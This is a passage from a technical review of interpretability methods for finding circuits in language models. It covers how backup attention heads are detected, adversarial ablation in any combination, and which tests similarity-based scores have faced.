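When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40. The method therefore finds backups for the particular heads removed, rather than just heads that matter in a damaged model. Adding the top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness measures how much of the model's behaviour under ablation the circuit misses.

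They also prove that a score can't reliably find backups if it uses only a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model. A fully inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same values for all three. This limitation affects co-activation screens, EAP and the patching tests that follow a screen. Scores based only on weights can still rank a backup's links highly, because weights don't depend on whether the backup is active. But those links would probably fail a later test of one link at a time and be counted as the screen's false positives.

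Conditional co-ablation requires researchers to know the main heads first. It also ranks heads, so finding the links that activate a backup would take further tests.

### Ablating in any combination

Most tests of a circuit ablate everything outside it at once. A circuit can pass such a test because the effects of the ablated components cancel. Suppose three components contribute 2, 5 and −5 to an output of 2. If a search keeps only the first, the output is still 2, so the other two appear irrelevant. But removing only the second gives −3, and removing only the third gives 7, so the model's output depends on both.

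Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use a stricter criterion in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, under which anything outside the circuit must be removable in any combination. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces that each read along one direction and write along another. For every input, a trained function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Multiplying each piece by any number from its g to 1 should hardly change the model's output.

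There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers try random ones and use gradient ascent to search for those that change the output most. They train the components and the importance function so that the output changes little under either kind of combination. In the example, the search would quickly find that removing only one of the two cancelling components changes the output, so both would count as important.

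They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 are important at each token. Keeping only the important pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so the decomposition withstands only a weak adversary.

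Braun and colleagues don't consider complete robustness necessary, because an adversary with enough freedom could make a circuit fail the test by combining many tiny effects that have nothing to do with the computation on a given input. The commenter on the weight-sparse replication suggested limiting that freedom by making the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, which would partly address the problem.

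This test probably would have caught some of the weight-sparse circuits that solve their tasks differently from the full model. A circuit that depends on the rest of the model being off should fail when parts of the rest are turned back on. But the test would not find an inactive backup. In the earlier example, where the output is the larger of 3 and 2, removing any part of the backup leaves the output unchanged as long as the main component stays. Finding backups requires removing parts of the circuit itself.

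### Tests that similarity scores have faced

Similarity-based methods have faced only a few of these tests. The table covers the main ones from earlier sections.

| Method | Do the selected parts work alone? | Does the model fail without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling coefficients between heads | Not tested | Yes in GPT-2 small and medium, unclear in GPT-Neo |
| Singular components of heads | Partly, for the inhibition signal | Small effects from removing one component |
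| Head co-activation | Not tested | Yes in OLMo 1B, conflicting results in OLMoE |
| Decoder cosine | Not tested as a circuit | Tested for individual features only |
| Effectiveness of virtual weights | Almost no increase in average loss with 55% of weights | Not tested |
| Concept circuits in image networks | Not tested | Logits fall more than for random neurons |

The best results, such as the loss of copying after ablating Wang's community of heads, mostly support the third claim. The second claim has less support. The pruned virtual weights preserve the average loss on ordinary text, but the pruned model could still make different errors on individual prompts. Decoder cosine has the weakest support as a way to find complete circuits, because it missed most of the strong effects in the Pythia atlas.

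No one has tested these methods with a systematic search for alternative circuits or an adversarial ablation. Accelerated and full path patching found pronoun circuits that differed greatly in size but worked about equally well, which is only indirect evidence about whether a circuit is unique. Chen and colleagues tested the stability of EAP and found that its Mary-and-John circuits changed when they replaced only the names in the prompts.

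Many of the successful tests also ablate whole components, although the scores are supposed to identify links. A test that keeps whole components can make an incomplete set of links look almost perfect. Makou and colleagues first kept only the links shared by all five conditions, then kept every outgoing link from the components where those links start. The second version was 22 percentage points more accurate in the smallest model and 85 points more accurate in the largest.

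A stricter test of Wang's map would ablate random subsets of the links between heads that the map leaves out, then search for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. Each subset takes one run per prompt, so testing 100 random subsets would take about as much computation as patching 50 individual links. Repeating the test after removing the strongest selected heads could also show whether the map omits links that matter only when a backup takes over.
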